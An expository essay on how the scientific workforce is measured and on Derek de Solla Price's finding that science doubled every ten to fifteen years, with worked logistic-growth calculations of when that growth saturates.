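# The Exponential Growth of the Scientific Workforce and Its Predicted Saturation

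## How scientists are counted and how growth is measured

The scientific workforce is everyone who does research as all or part of their job, including university staff and their doctoral students, government scientists, and company researchers. Around 1960 the historian Derek de Solla Price found that science had been doubling every ten to fifteen years, and he argued that this could not continue. Much of the later disagreement about whether he was right comes from people measuring different things. In astronomy, the number of authors doubles about every sixteen years, while the number of papers doubles only about every thirty-five. A country's scientific workforce can also keep growing for decades while the country awards the same number of doctorates each year.

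### Doubling times and ceilings

A quantity grows exponentially when it adds the same percentage each year, so that the additions get bigger as the quantity does. A workforce growing at 5% a year adds 50 people when it has 1,000 and 5,000 when it has 100,000. Written out, N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the size at the start, r the yearly growth rate and t the number of years. The doubling time T is the number of years it takes N to reach 2N₀. That requires e^(rT) = 2, and taking logarithms gives

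T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

or, with the rate in per cent, about 70 divided by the rate.

Knödlseder (2026), in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, reports that between 1975 and 2025 the number of people signing astronomy papers in a year grew by an average of 4.3% a year, the number of papers by 2.0% and the number of pages by 3.2%. Dividing 70 by each rate gives doubling times of 16, 35 and 22 years, the same values that he reports. Over fifty years, growth of 4.3% a year multiplies a quantity by about eight, while growth of 2.0% multiplies it by less than three.

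No workforce can grow exponentially for ever, if only because it would run out of people. The simplest curve with a limit built in is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, the maximum that the curve approaches; t₀ is the year in which N reaches half of K; and r is the growth rate when N is far below K. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/K), so a workforce at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of r, one at half its ceiling grows at half of r, and one close to its ceiling barely grows. Saturation means this slowing, not a decline in the size of the workforce.

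A logistic curve is very hard to tell from exponential growth when the workforce is far below its ceiling. Three possible futures illustrate this for a workforce of 10,000 with r = 0.069, which would double every ten years if nothing held it back.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 38,800 | 39,400 |
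| 40 | 160,000 | 139,100 | 148,800 |
| 60 | 640,000 | 392,600 | 486,700 |
| 80 | 2,560,000 | 721,100 | 1,125,300 |

After twenty years the three workforces differ by at most 3%, and the two with ceilings differ by at most 1.5%, even though one ceiling is twice as high as the other. A census of scientists that fluctuates by a few per cent from year to year could not distinguish them. In all three cases, someone who had only the first two rows could accurately report that growth was exponential and showed no sign of a limit.

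Statisticians have the same difficulty when they fit such curves. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a logistic curve fitted only to observations from the early and middle phases of growth leaves an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that assuming a logistic shape always produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate's precision is spurious if the early observations carry no information about the ceiling. The paper's example is the spread of a new technology, where the first buyers may differ in kind from the majority who come later, so their behaviour gives no clue to how large the majority will be. The same could well be true of a young research field, since its first recruits need not resemble the people it would have to attract later.

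### Whom to count

One way to count scientists is to count the names in a biographical directory or on the membership roll of a learned society. The result depends on the list's admission rules and on how diligently its keepers remove the dead and the retired. Knödlseder notes that International Astronomical Union membership varies considerably between countries for such reasons and includes inactive astronomers, and that national reports on the profession sometimes cover only people with tenure.

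Doctorates are easier to count because universities record them. But a doctorate marks only a possible entry into the profession, since many graduates take other work. The count also misses researchers without the degree.

Governments therefore ask employers, and most follow the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries that sets standards for comparable statistics. The manual defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge", who conduct research and improve or develop such things as theories, instruments, software and operational methods. The classification depends on the work a person does, not on job title, degree or seniority, so a technician without a doctorate who does a researcher's tasks on a project counts as a researcher. So do managers who plan the scientific side of other people's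 research, and doctoral students engaged in research and development (R&D). The wider category of R&D personnel also includes technicians and support staff, and a careless comparison can easily set one country's researchers beside another's R&D personnel. The 2015 edition is still current, and the OECD has since issued complementary guidance.

Under the manual, countries should count doctoral students who receive a salary or grant for their research, but may choose whether to count those without funding. Two countries with identical universities could therefore report different totals.

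Software work is also hard to classify. OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, states that a software project, including one in machine learning, counts as R&D only if it meets the manual's five criteria, and that many do not fully meet the criteria of novelty, creativity and uncertainty. It also calls for statisticians to reconsider how they sort software developers into researchers and technicians. In fields where much of the research is writing code, that decision can move a large share of the staff into or out of the count.

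Statisticians count researchers either by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE). A headcount counts each person as one. FTE divides the hours a person actually spends on R&D in a year by the hours people conventionally work in that year, up to a maximum of 1. A full-time employee who spends 30% of her time on research is 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40% contract who does research for 60% of his time, and only for half the year, is 0.12 FTE, just above the threshold of 0.1 (about twenty working days a year) below which the Frascati Manual advises leaving people out of both counts. A headcount would still count him the same as a full-time laboratory scientist. It may even count him twice if he has two employers, because headcounts add up reports from employers. For these reasons, the OECD treats FTE as the main statistic for comparing countries.

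The choice between headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) affects measured growth as well as size. For example, a university with 100 professors who spend 40% of their time on research and 50 doctoral students who do only research has 150 researchers by headcount and 90 in FTE. If it hires 30 more professors over ten years, but more teaching cuts professors' research time to 30%, its headcount rises by a fifth to 180 while its FTE falls to 89.

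Finally, one can count the names on published papers. This needs no survey and can be done for years far in the past. It includes anyone who publishes in the field, which, as Knödlseder points out, takes in amateurs, engineers, journalists and research managers, but it misses everyone who publishes nothing that year. He found 59,940 people who published astronomy papers in 2025. By looking for people who had published both before and after a given year but not during it, he estimated that about 40% of active astronomers publish nothing in a typical year, which puts the whole community at about 100,000. The estimate depends on how many years someone can go without publishing before being counted as having left. He allowed ten years; five would give 86,900 astronomers and fifteen would give 110,000. Researchers who never publish, as can happen in companies, are missed whichever limit is used.

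A new name in a database may belong to an existing scientist. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines computer science papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their papers, often before formal publication. Roughly three-quarters of the people who posted their first such paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. So part of the growth in arXiv's authors comes from existing researchers starting to post there.

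### Stock and flow

The stock of scientists is the number of people working as scientists at a given time. The flow is the number who enter the profession in a year, for example with new doctorates. Because careers last for decades, the two can follow very different trends.

Suppose a country's universities have doubled their output of doctorates every ten years for a long time, and every graduate becomes a scientist and works for forty years. In the year when output reaches 1,000, the government permanently freezes it. The stock of scientists is then about 14,000, most of them young because recent classes were much bigger than old ones. The following year 1,000 people enter and only about 70 retire. The country has about 23,000 scientists ten years after the freeze, 31,000 after twenty and 37,500 after thirty. The stock settles at 40,000 after forty years, when the last of the smaller classes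 has retired. That is the yearly flow of graduates times the length of a career.

The workforce has nearly tripled since the annual number of new doctorates stopped growing. Someone counting only doctorates would conclude that exponential growth ended in the year of the freeze, but the workforce grew by about 5% a year over the next decade, then 3%, then less than 2%. Even if the government had halved the intake, the workforce would have kept growing at first, because 500 entrants would still have far outnumbered 70 retirements.

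Real careers are often much shorter than forty years. If half of the graduates in the invented country left research after five years, the stock would settle at 22,500. Turnover among published authors is higher still. Knödlseder found that in an average year 28% of astronomy's authors are publishing for the first time and 23% for the last. In the records of Li and colleagues, about 156,000 people posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 and about 309,000 did so in 2025. More than half of the 2021 authors posted none in 2025, and about 240,000 of the 2025 authors were new or returning. With that much turnover, a stall in recruitment would affect the stock within a few years, without the long delay in the invented country.

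### Why papers are a poor stand-in for people

Many statements about the growth of science rest on counts of papers, since papers are easier to find than people. If each paper's credit is split equally among its authors, the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average output per author. Output per author equals the number of papers the average author signs divided by the average number of authors on a paper. The growth rate of papers is therefore the growth rate of authors plus the growth rate of output per author, and the latter may be negative.

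If ten researchers each write one paper alone, they produce ten papers. If they pair up the next year and each sign two papers, they again produce ten, although their publication lists grow twice as fast. Li and colleagues report a similar change in computer science papers on arXiv. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average author went from signing 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, while the average paper went from 2.64 authors to 4.75. Output per author, with each paper divided among its authors, therefore fell by 14.9%.

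In computer science, the number of papers still tracks the number of authors fairly well, because growth in authors accounts for nearly all the growth in papers and the fall in output per author is small by comparison. In astronomy, authors grow by 4.3% a year and papers by only 2.0%, so output per author shrinks by about 2.3% a year and halves every thirty years. Estimating the growth in astronomers from their papers would miss more than half of the growth rate. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) describes an intermediate case, a body of papers reaching back more than a century. The number of authors in it doubled every 10.4 years, slightly faster than the number of papers, while the average team grew from little more than one person to about four. Paper counts alone are not enough to tell which of these patterns a field follows.

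Output per person also depends on who is counted. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, followed 41,427 researchers from Western countries who first published between 1900 and 1998, each for the first fifteen years of their career. Researchers' names appeared on more papers over the century, but their number of co-authors grew faster, so their output did not increase once credit was divided among co-authors. The sample excludes anyone who stopped publishing within those fifteen years, and such people greatly affect an average over all authors. In computer science, researchers who published on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41% after credit is divided among co-authors, yet the average for the whole field barely changed, because many newcomers joined whose output was about a third of that of these established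 authors.

Journal counts are an even less direct measure of the number of scientists, since one journal may print twenty papers a year and another twenty thousand. Cumulative totals also need care. The number of journals ever founded, or of papers ever published, cannot fall, and it keeps rising as long as any are added, even if the yearly additions stopped growing long ago.

### Reference classes

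A forecaster who cannot tell from the early part of a curve where it will level off can look at other cases that are further along. A reference class is a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. The forecaster takes the spread of their outcomes as a first estimate, then adjusts it for whatever is different about the new case.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference class. A scientific field whose workforce has doubled every five years for fifteen years could be compared with other scientific fields that once grew that fast. If fifteen of twenty such fields slowed down within the following decade, the first estimate for a slowdown in that time is 75%. But the field could also be compared with young industries, and if only four of ten of those slowed down as soon, the estimate is 40%. There is no formula for choosing between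 the two classes, so a forecaster has to argue that the past cases are similar to the present one, for example by checking whether the same factor, such as public budgets or the supply of graduates, limited growth then and limits it now. The available past cases are also a selective sample, because a field that grew quickly for a few years and then collapsed may be missing from the data.

The cases must also use the same measure. In the invented country where the annual number of new doctorates is frozen, a growth spell measured by flow would end in the year of the freeze, while one measured by stock would last up to forty years longer.

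## Price's finding: science doubling every ten to fifteen years

Price was a physicist before he became a historian, and he began measuring science by accident. *The Science of Impact* reports that he was looking after a set of the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal of the Royal Society of London, for a library that did not yet have its building. He kept the volumes by his bed, read them from cover to cover within a year and sorted them into piles by decade. The heights of the 28 piles traced an exponential curve.

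Others had noticed such growth before Price. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he acknowledged that several people had discovered it independently, and referred readers to two of them. E. Wyndham Hulme gave two lectures in Cambridge in 1922 on "statistical bibliography", the use of publication counts to trace the growth of civilisation, and published them in 1923. Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University in Connecticut, calculated in 1944 that American research libraries were doubling in size every sixteen years on average. *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) quotes his projection that, at this rate, Yale's library would hold about 200 million volumes on more than 6,000 miles of shelves by 2040, and would need over six thousand people to catalogue new arrivals. Rider's figure reflects university budgets as well as the growth of science,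 because research libraries buy books on every subject. *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) cites an earlier observer, the American historian Henry Adams, who remarked on the acceleration in 1905.

Price added much longer data series, some reaching back to the seventeenth century, and the claim that the numbers of people, papers and journals all grew according to the same law.

### Papers, 1951

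Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, plotted the running totals of papers in two bibliographies. For one of them, *Physics Abstracts*, which summarises papers from the whole of physics, he counted every entry since January 1900. Between 1920 and 1937 the total grew exponentially with very little deviation, doubling every ten or eleven years. He pointed out that, with growth this fast, physicists publishing at the current rate could produce as many papers as all their predecessors in about sixteen years. He also concluded that the world wars had prevented more physics papers than they had stimulated. But the seventeen years from 1920 to 1937 cover only about one and a half doublings, too few to distinguish an exponential curve from a logistic one.

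The other bibliography covered a single topic in mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices. Price used a history of the subject by the mathematician Thomas Muir for papers up to 1919, and two reviewing journals for the 1930s and 1940s. He had no data for the 1920s and drew the curve across the gap arbitrarily. The total started at one paper in 1760 and doubled every 11.8 years until 1880. This thousandfold increase, over ten doublings, is much better evidence of exponential growth than the physics curve. After 1880 the total rose along a straight line, so mathematicians were publishing roughly the same number of papers on the topic each year (about 70, calculated from Price's equation). Price considered whether the bibliography had become less complete, but thought this unlikely to account for so long a change.

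Neither count includes people. Price assumed that the number of papers published in a year is proportional to the number of researchers, and he reported that rough calculations supported this for recent years. If so, a field that grows exponentially attracts recruits in proportion to its activity, and a field with a constant yearly output has a constant staff. Price used the assumption to estimate that physics would need just under four times as many researchers in twenty years. The assumption fails when output per person changes, as it has in astronomy since 1975.

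Price mentioned one direct count of people, the membership rolls of various learned societies, and said it gave similar curves. He warned against generalising from two examples and left open whether a doubling time of about eleven years was a universal constant.

### Journals, 1961

The fifteen-year figure comes from Price's book *Science Since Babylon* (1961), which he developed from lectures at Yale in 1959. He reported that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the mid-seventeenth century. He calculated that this meant a tenfold increase in fifty years and a millionfold increase in three hundred. The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon* reprints the central passages with page numbers.

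The factor of a million comes from arithmetic rather than a count. In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist Goodstein (1994) reads the same graph as showing steady growth only from about 1700, which gives a factor of 100,000 over 250 years. Price himself used the smaller factor in a recorded lecture, *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*.

The graph shows the cumulative number of journals founded, as Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out, so a journal that closed after two issues stays in the total. In the Chicago lecture, Price said that two of every three journals founded had closed, leaving about 35,000 still publishing.

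Counting closed journals along with living ones need not change the doubling time. Suppose the number of living journals grows by 5% a year while 10% of them close each year. New journals must then equal 15% of the living ones, 10% to replace the closures and 5% for growth. If these rates have held for a long time, the total ever founded also grows by 5% a year, so the same new journals equal 5% of that total. The living journals are therefore a third of the total, as Price said, and both numbers double in about fifteen years as long as the rates hold.

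When the rates of founding and closure change, the number of journals ever founded can stop tracking the number still publishing. With 35,000 journals still publishing and 105,000 ever founded, suppose that publishers cut back to 3,500 new titles a year, just enough to replace the closures. The number of current journals would stop growing at once, but the total ever founded would still double over the next thirty years.

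A bigger difficulty is that the lists include titles with little science in them. Price told his Chicago audience that the standard list of the world's scientific periodicals, which he used for his own time, repeated some titles, missed the newest and included general journals that print only a few scientific papers. Lists for earlier periods can be even less selective. Topham's *New Formats for New Readers* describes a directory of nineteenth-century British periodicals whose thousands of titles under "science" or "medicine" include an illustrated magazine for the London suburb of Ealing. Topham adds that scientific periodicals multiplied in that century partly because periodicals in general did, as industrial printing spread.

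Shuttleworth and Charnley (2016), in *Science periodicals in the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries*, give around 100 science periodicals at the start of the nineteenth century and an estimated 10,000 at its end. That is a doubling almost exactly every fifteen years, although such round numbers may themselves come from Price's curve. At that pace the total would have reached 160,000 by 1960. In 1963 Price estimated that some 50,000 had been founded, of which 30,000 were still appearing. The 50,000 implies a doubling time of about 26 years since 1900, while the 105,000 implied by his lecture would make it about 18.

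A 1935 newspaper item in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, describes a list of 28,193 scientific journals in the five principal languages alone, compiled by W. A. Smith of the British Museum. If the number grew from there to 50,000 by 1963, the doubling time would be more than thirty years. The compilers had different rules, so none of these estimates is very reliable by itself, but all three are longer than fifteen years. The fifteen-year law for journals seems to fit the twentieth century less well than the nineteenth.

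Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, thought the journal counts were misleading. He wrote in *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth* (1991) that library catalogues keep titles that closed long ago, and that trade magazines, newsletters and annual reports inflate the numbers. More than 80% of the citations in his index went to fewer than 1,000 journals. His company sold an index to a selection of journals, so he had a commercial interest in the view that a selection is enough. But Price had reached a similar view by 1965, when he wrote that a very large fraction of the 35,000 current journals were "merely a distant background noise". Counting these marginal journals affects the doubling time only if their share of the total changed. If that share rose, the number of journals that scientists used grew more slowly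 than Price's curve.

### People, 1963

*Little Science, Big Science* (1963) began as lectures at Brookhaven National Laboratory in June 1962. In it, Price called exponential growth the fundamental law of any analysis of science and held that science doubles every ten to fifteen years, whether measured by people or publications. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Price's graphs covered scientists, scientific societies, journals, articles and distinguished scientists.

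The reviewer also reported that the number of really good scientists, and the amount of really good work, doubled only every twenty years. This figure is based on a rule Price proposed, that the number of good scientists grows as the square root of the number of all scientists. If the total quadruples, the number of good scientists only doubles, so it takes twice as long to double as the whole workforce. The twenty-year figure therefore corresponds to a workforce that doubles every ten years. If the workforce had doubled every fifteen years, the number of good scientists would have taken thirty.

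Price's 1965 paper gives a closely related rule about output, that roughly the square root of the number of authors produces about half of the literature. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand of them would write half the papers and, he guessed, 70 to 80% of the important ones. He conceded that the number of papers someone writes does not correlate perfectly with the importance of their work. Garfield and the sociologist Robert Merton remark in their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986) that he liked to speak of "laws" where others would have spoken of hypotheses.

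In the Chicago lecture, Price proposed counting as a scientist anyone who had ever written or co-authored a paper in one of the listed journals. He found that the distribution of output among authors had hardly changed in two or three centuries, so one could estimate the number of scientists in any country, field or period from the volume of its literature, even for times when nobody took a census of scientists. But because these estimates are computed from papers, they cannot confirm that people and papers grow at the same rate.

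### Which quantity doubles in fifteen years

In *Networks of Scientific Papers* (1965), Price also assumed that the literature in all fields together was growing by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. Every 100 existing papers in a field would then lead to 7 new ones each year. newsfan's *a marker is put* (2007) reproduces the passage. By Price's figures, the number of journals grew by only 5% a year. If both rates are right, the average number of papers per journal grew by about 2% a year and doubled every thirty-five years.

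| Quantity | Doubling time | Period | Where Price gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics papers | 10–11 years | 1920–1937 | 1951 paper |
| Papers on determinants and matrices | 11.8 years | 1760–1880 | 1951 paper |
| Journals founded | 15 years | from the mid-17th century | *Science Since Babylon* |
| American science | 10 years | around 1960 | *Science Since Babylon* |
| Scientists or publications, all fields | 10–15 years | 1660s to about 1960 | *Little Science, Big Science* |
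| Good scientists and good work | 20 years | 1660s to about 1960 | *Little Science, Big Science* |
| All papers | 10 years | "a few centuries" | *Networks of Scientific Papers* |

The fifteen-year figure thus applies primarily to journals. Price wrote that in the United States, science grew eightfold in the time everything nonscientific took to double, which implies a thirty-year doubling time for the rest of American life.

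According to Goodstein, Price regarded the journal curve as a suitable stand-in for any measure of the size of science, and later writers have applied the doubling time to different measures. In a 1972 passage quoted in Science Surf's *Doubling time*, Merton and Harriet Zuckerman gave "about fifteen years" as the doubling time of the population of scientists. The Takeaway's *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012) gives a growth rate of 4.7% a year for all scientific knowledge since the seventeenth century, which also means doubling about every fifteen years. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, applies the ten to fifteen years from Price's 1963 book to journals, while Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science, 1900–2020*, apply it to publications. Over a working lifetime of fifty years, a quantity that doubles every fifteen years grows tenfold, and one that doubles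 every ten years grows 32-fold.

### Why most scientists are always alive

The best-known claim in *Little Science, Big Science* is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. Price called this share the coefficient of immediacy. Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes* gives the full passage, in which Price also says that a young scientist who looks back at the end of a normal life span will find that 80 to 90% of all scientific work was done in that time.

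The claim that most scientists who have ever lived are alive today follows from steady growth. Suppose that 800,000 people have ever become scientists, that this total has doubled every fifteen years, and that each scientist lives for 45 years after entering the profession. The total was 400,000 fifteen years ago, 200,000 thirty years ago and 100,000 forty-five years ago. Only those first 100,000 have died, so 700,000 of the 800,000, or 87.5%, are still alive.

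In general, let T be the doubling time and L the number of years between entering science and dying. Everyone who entered more than L years ago is dead, and L years ago the total was 2^(−L/T) times what it is today. The rest are alive:

share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years, the share of all scientists in history who are alive today is 80% when they live 35 years after entering science and 90% when they live 50. Price's range of 80 to 90% therefore covers any plausible length of life. With the ten-year doubling time he gave for American science, and 45 years of life after entry, the share would be 96%, so his range fits a doubling time of fifteen years, not ten. Counting only scientists who are still working, a fifteen-year doubling time and a forty-year career give 84%.

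The calculation assumes that all scientists live equally long after entering science, but this has little effect on the result. If half lived for another 35 years and half for another 55, the share would be 86% instead of 87.5%.

The formula gives the same share at any date if the doubling time and the number of years scientists live after entering science are the same. If science had been doubling every fifteen years for several generations before 1800, and scientists then lived as long after entering as they do now, seven-eighths of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive in 1800 too. If they lived only 35 years after entering, the share was still 80%. Price recognized this and concluded that exponential growth alone could not explain what was new about the large, expensive science of the mid-twentieth century, because growth had been just as steady in 1700.

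The share depends on the growth rate. If the yearly number of new scientists stopped rising today, the share would fall from 87.5% to about two-thirds within forty-five years. If that number instead kept doubling every thirty years, the share would eventually reach 65%.

### Why science grows in proportion to its size

Price found it odd that journals "breed more journals" in proportion to how many already existed, when publishers might have founded a fixed number each year, and he gave two explanations for this.

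The earlier paper, from 1951, compares research to geographical exploration. In unknown territory each discovery stimulates more, so growth is exponential. In familiar territory researchers consolidate and work at a steady pace, so the literature grows by the same amount each year. Price suggested that research on determinants made this shift after 1880, as the research front moved on and recruitment slowed. He added that the smoothness of his curves showed how little any single great discovery changed the overall pace.

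In 1965 Price tried to derive the growth rate from citations. He estimated that the average paper receives one new citation every year after its publication. A typical paper then cited about twelve others, so every twelve existing papers lead to one new paper a year, which is growth of about 8%. Papers become less useful with age, but the growth of the literature makes up for this. After ten years a paper is half as likely to be cited by any given new paper, but twice as many papers are available to cite it.

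Price's calculation does not by itself explain why science grows at 8% a year. If each new paper cites R earlier ones and the literature grows by a fraction g each year, the average existing paper must receive R × g citations a year, whatever the reason for the growth. With twelve references per paper, that is about one citation a year at 8% growth and about half a citation at 4%. The calculation would explain the 8% only if something other than the growth itself kept the citation rate at one a year. Price's evidence for this was that the citation rate seemed to have stayed much the same.

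The result is also sensitive to the length of the reference list. Twelve references give a doubling time of a little over eight years. In the Chicago lecture, Price put the usual number at about fifteen, which gives ten years. The average paper would need about 22 references to give the fifteen-year doubling time of journals.

Price argued in the lecture that a physics department has the same chance of going from ten doctorates a year to twenty as from a hundred to two hundred. If so, departments of every size grow by the same percentage, and the whole system grows exponentially. He also thought that turnover was much higher than the net growth rate suggested. Growth of 7% a year might consist of 17% entering and 10% leaving, because most authors who publish one or two papers never publish again. Turnover among astronomy's authors has been even higher in recent decades.

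When growth is the difference between two large flows, a modest change in either flow has a large effect on growth. If entries in Price's example fell from 17% to 12% and departures stayed at 10%, growth would drop from 7% to 2%, and the doubling time would increase from ten years to thirty-five. The citation calculation cannot predict such a drop because it does not include the supply of graduates or the money to employ them.

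## The prediction that growth must level off

Price did not expect the growth he had measured to last. In 1961 passages reprinted by the Portal Wiki, he warned that a process more vigorous than any population explosion or inflation had to lead to a larger catastrophe than either. In *Little Science, Big Science* he argued that exponential growth was only the early part of a logistic curve. Merton and Garfield, in their foreword to the book's later edition, thought that the logistic shape deserved more notice than the size of the increase.

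He argues that the number of scientists is growing faster than the population, so if both trends continued, there would eventually be more scientists than people. Long before that, science will run short of recruits, talent or money, and its growth must therefore slow, following an S-shaped curve.

### Scientists multiply faster than people

Price's best-known illustration comes from his 1963 book, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. He argued that science had grown by five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold) and could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and they would cost twice as much money as the country had. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

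An increase of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, takes about 6.6 doublings. That is 66 years if science doubles every ten years and 100 years if it doubles every fifteen, so doomsday falls between 2029 and 2063, counting from 1963. In 1961 Price had looked further ahead and found that another couple of centuries of normal growth would produce dozens of scientists for every person and dog in the world. Two hundred years at a fifteen-year doubling time is about 13 doublings, roughly a ten-thousandfold increase.

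The figure of two scientists per person seems to come from the size of American science at the time. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books reported that trained scientific workers made up about 2% of the labour force, and that R&D took about 2% of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. A hundredfold increase would bring R&D spending to 200% of GNP, or twice as much money as the country had. The same increase would give two scientists per worker, but only about two-fifths of Americans were in the labour force, so there would be 0.8 scientists per inhabitant.

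The illustration also omits population growth. If scientists double every ten years and the workforce doubles every thirty (the rate Price gave for everything nonscientific in America), then scientists' share of the workforce doubles every fifteen years, because 1/10 − 1/30 = 1/15. If scientists double only every fifteen years, their share doubles every thirty years. Starting from 2%, the share would reach various levels after the following times.

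| Share of the workforce doing science | Scientists double every 10 years | Scientists double every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 35 years | 70 years |
| 20% | 50 years | 100 years |
| 100% | 85 years | 169 years |

So allowing for population growth can delay the absurd outcome by decades but cannot prevent it. The table also shows that raising the ceiling from 10% to 20% doubles the eventual number of scientists but allows only fifteen or thirty more years of unchecked growth. Price concluded in 1961 that letting science grow unchecked for "only one or two more doubling periods" could not be worth sacrificing everything else people care about.

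### People, talent and money

No country could put its whole workforce into laboratories, so the real ceiling must be far below 100%. In his 1965 paper Price wrote that the most developed nations were approaching saturation of "literature, manpower, and money". According to the reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he saw the symptoms in common complaints of the time: governments worried about recruiting enough scientists, scientists could not keep up with their colleagues' publications, and public spending on research was becoming alarmingly large.

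The limit on how much scientists can read is the easiest to get around. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, but does not have to read every paper published. Price found that active researchers gather in groups of about a hundred, which he called invisible colleges, whose members meet and send each other drafts before publication. When a field outgrows such a group, a new one can form. Reading time therefore limits the size of a group much more than it limits the size of science.

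By Price's square-root rule, a country that wants twice as many good scientists must train four times as many scientists altogether. In the Chicago lecture, Price named the supply of highly talented people as one of two difficulties that the leading countries were already meeting. But his rule describes how the quality of recruits falls as a profession expands, not how many able people a population contains or how many of them never had the chance to study science. Price thought science was growing quickly in the newer scientific nations because they were using their people's abilities for the first time.

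The other difficulty he named was cost. Price held that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Doubling the scientists quadruples the bill, so each scientist costs twice as much as before. One reason he gave is competition for people: to attract more recruits, employers have to offer better salaries and better facilities. Combining this with the square-root rule gives a startling result. If G is the number of good scientists, N the number of all scientists and C the cost, then

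N ∝ G² and C ∝ N², so C ∝ G⁴

Tripling the number of good scientists multiplies the cost by 3⁴ = 81. According to the reviewer, Price concluded that this would take more than twice the GNP. If R&D starts at 2% of GNP, the new cost is 162% of GNP, and it exceeds 200% only if R&D starts at about 2.5%.

The rule that research costs grow with the square of the number of scientists is the weakest of these. Price noted that research had not taken a growing share of the American economy before the Second World War, so the rule described less than twenty years of data. During those years the government was paying for nuclear weapons, missiles and then space flight. In the Chicago lecture he complained that national figures lumped this kind of technology together with science.

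Still, the spending figures fit the rule fairly well. In *Towards a Science of Science*, the crystallographers Bernal and Mackay reported that American R&D spending would reach about $21 billion in 1965, or 3.2% of GNP, after growing by 13% a year for thirteen years. At that rate, spending doubles every 5.6 years. If spending quadruples whenever the number of scientists doubles, their number should have doubled about every eleven years, which is within Price's range. The federal government's contribution had recently been doubling every four years, and Bernal and Mackay thought that this could not go on for very long. They expected that the United States, like poorer countries, would have to choose between expensive projects.

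Exponential growth in science would exhaust the available money much sooner than the supply of people. Price (1964) calculated that R&D spending, if it kept growing at its rate at the time, would consume the whole of GNP before the end of the century. In Bernal and Mackay's figures, spending starts at 3.2% of GNP in 1965 and grows by 13% a year. At that rate it would equal the whole of 1965 GNP after 28 years, in 1993. If GNP also grew by 5% a year, the date would move to 2012, so Price's date holds only if the economy barely grows.

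Reaching a limit on the share of GNP spent on research would not stop the workforce from growing. If a government holds that share fixed and the economy grows by 3% a year, the research budget also grows by 3% a year. If costs rise as the square of the number of scientists, the number of scientists can then grow by about 1.5% a year and double every 47 years.

Governments and scientists can also raise the limit on growth. Ekers, in *Big and Small*, discusses astronomy, where bigger telescopes eventually cost more than anyone can pay. New technology sometimes helps, for example when engineers pack complicated electronics into parts that are cheap to copy. Larger organisations also help, and Ekers credits Price with recognising their importance. Work moves from the individual researcher to the institute, then to the national facility, and then to an international project such as the Square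 Kilometre Array, a radio telescope that many countries are funding together. Each step gives a field more money, but a project that already includes most of the world's governments can add few more.

### Three doublings, whatever the ceiling

Price offered a timetable for the slowdown as well. Price wrote in 1965 that passing from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling periods, "independent of the size or nature of the ceiling". He did not include the proof, but it follows from the logistic formula. Write f = N/K for the fraction of the ceiling that the workforce has reached. Rearranging the formula gives

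f / (1 − f) = e^(r(t − t₀))

The left side compares the places that scientists have filled with the places still empty. Unlike the workforce, this ratio never slows down. It grows at the full rate r from beginning to end, and so doubles once in every doubling period of free growth. When the workforce is at 10% of its ceiling, the ratio is 1/9. At 50% it is 1. A ninefold increase takes

ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2 doublings

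The result does not depend on the ceiling K, so a country with room for ten thousand scientists takes as long as one with room for ten million. Price's three doublings also match the rise from 25% to 75% of the ceiling, where the ratio again increases ninefold, from 1/3 to 3. But going from 10% to 90% increases the ratio 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes 6.3 doublings.

Price dated the onset of the slowdown in the leading countries to about 1950, and expected "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years later, which means between 1980 and 1995. By this reckoning, the leading countries in 1965 were between a third and a half of the way through the transition. If "onset" means 10% of the ceiling, the logistic curve gives these dates:

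| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with free growth | Free doubling time 10 years | Free doubling time 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1950 | 1950 |
| 25% | 75% | 1966 | 1974 |
| 50% | 50% | 1982 | 1998 |
| 75% | 25% | 1998 | 2021 |
| 90% | 10% | 2013 | 2045 |

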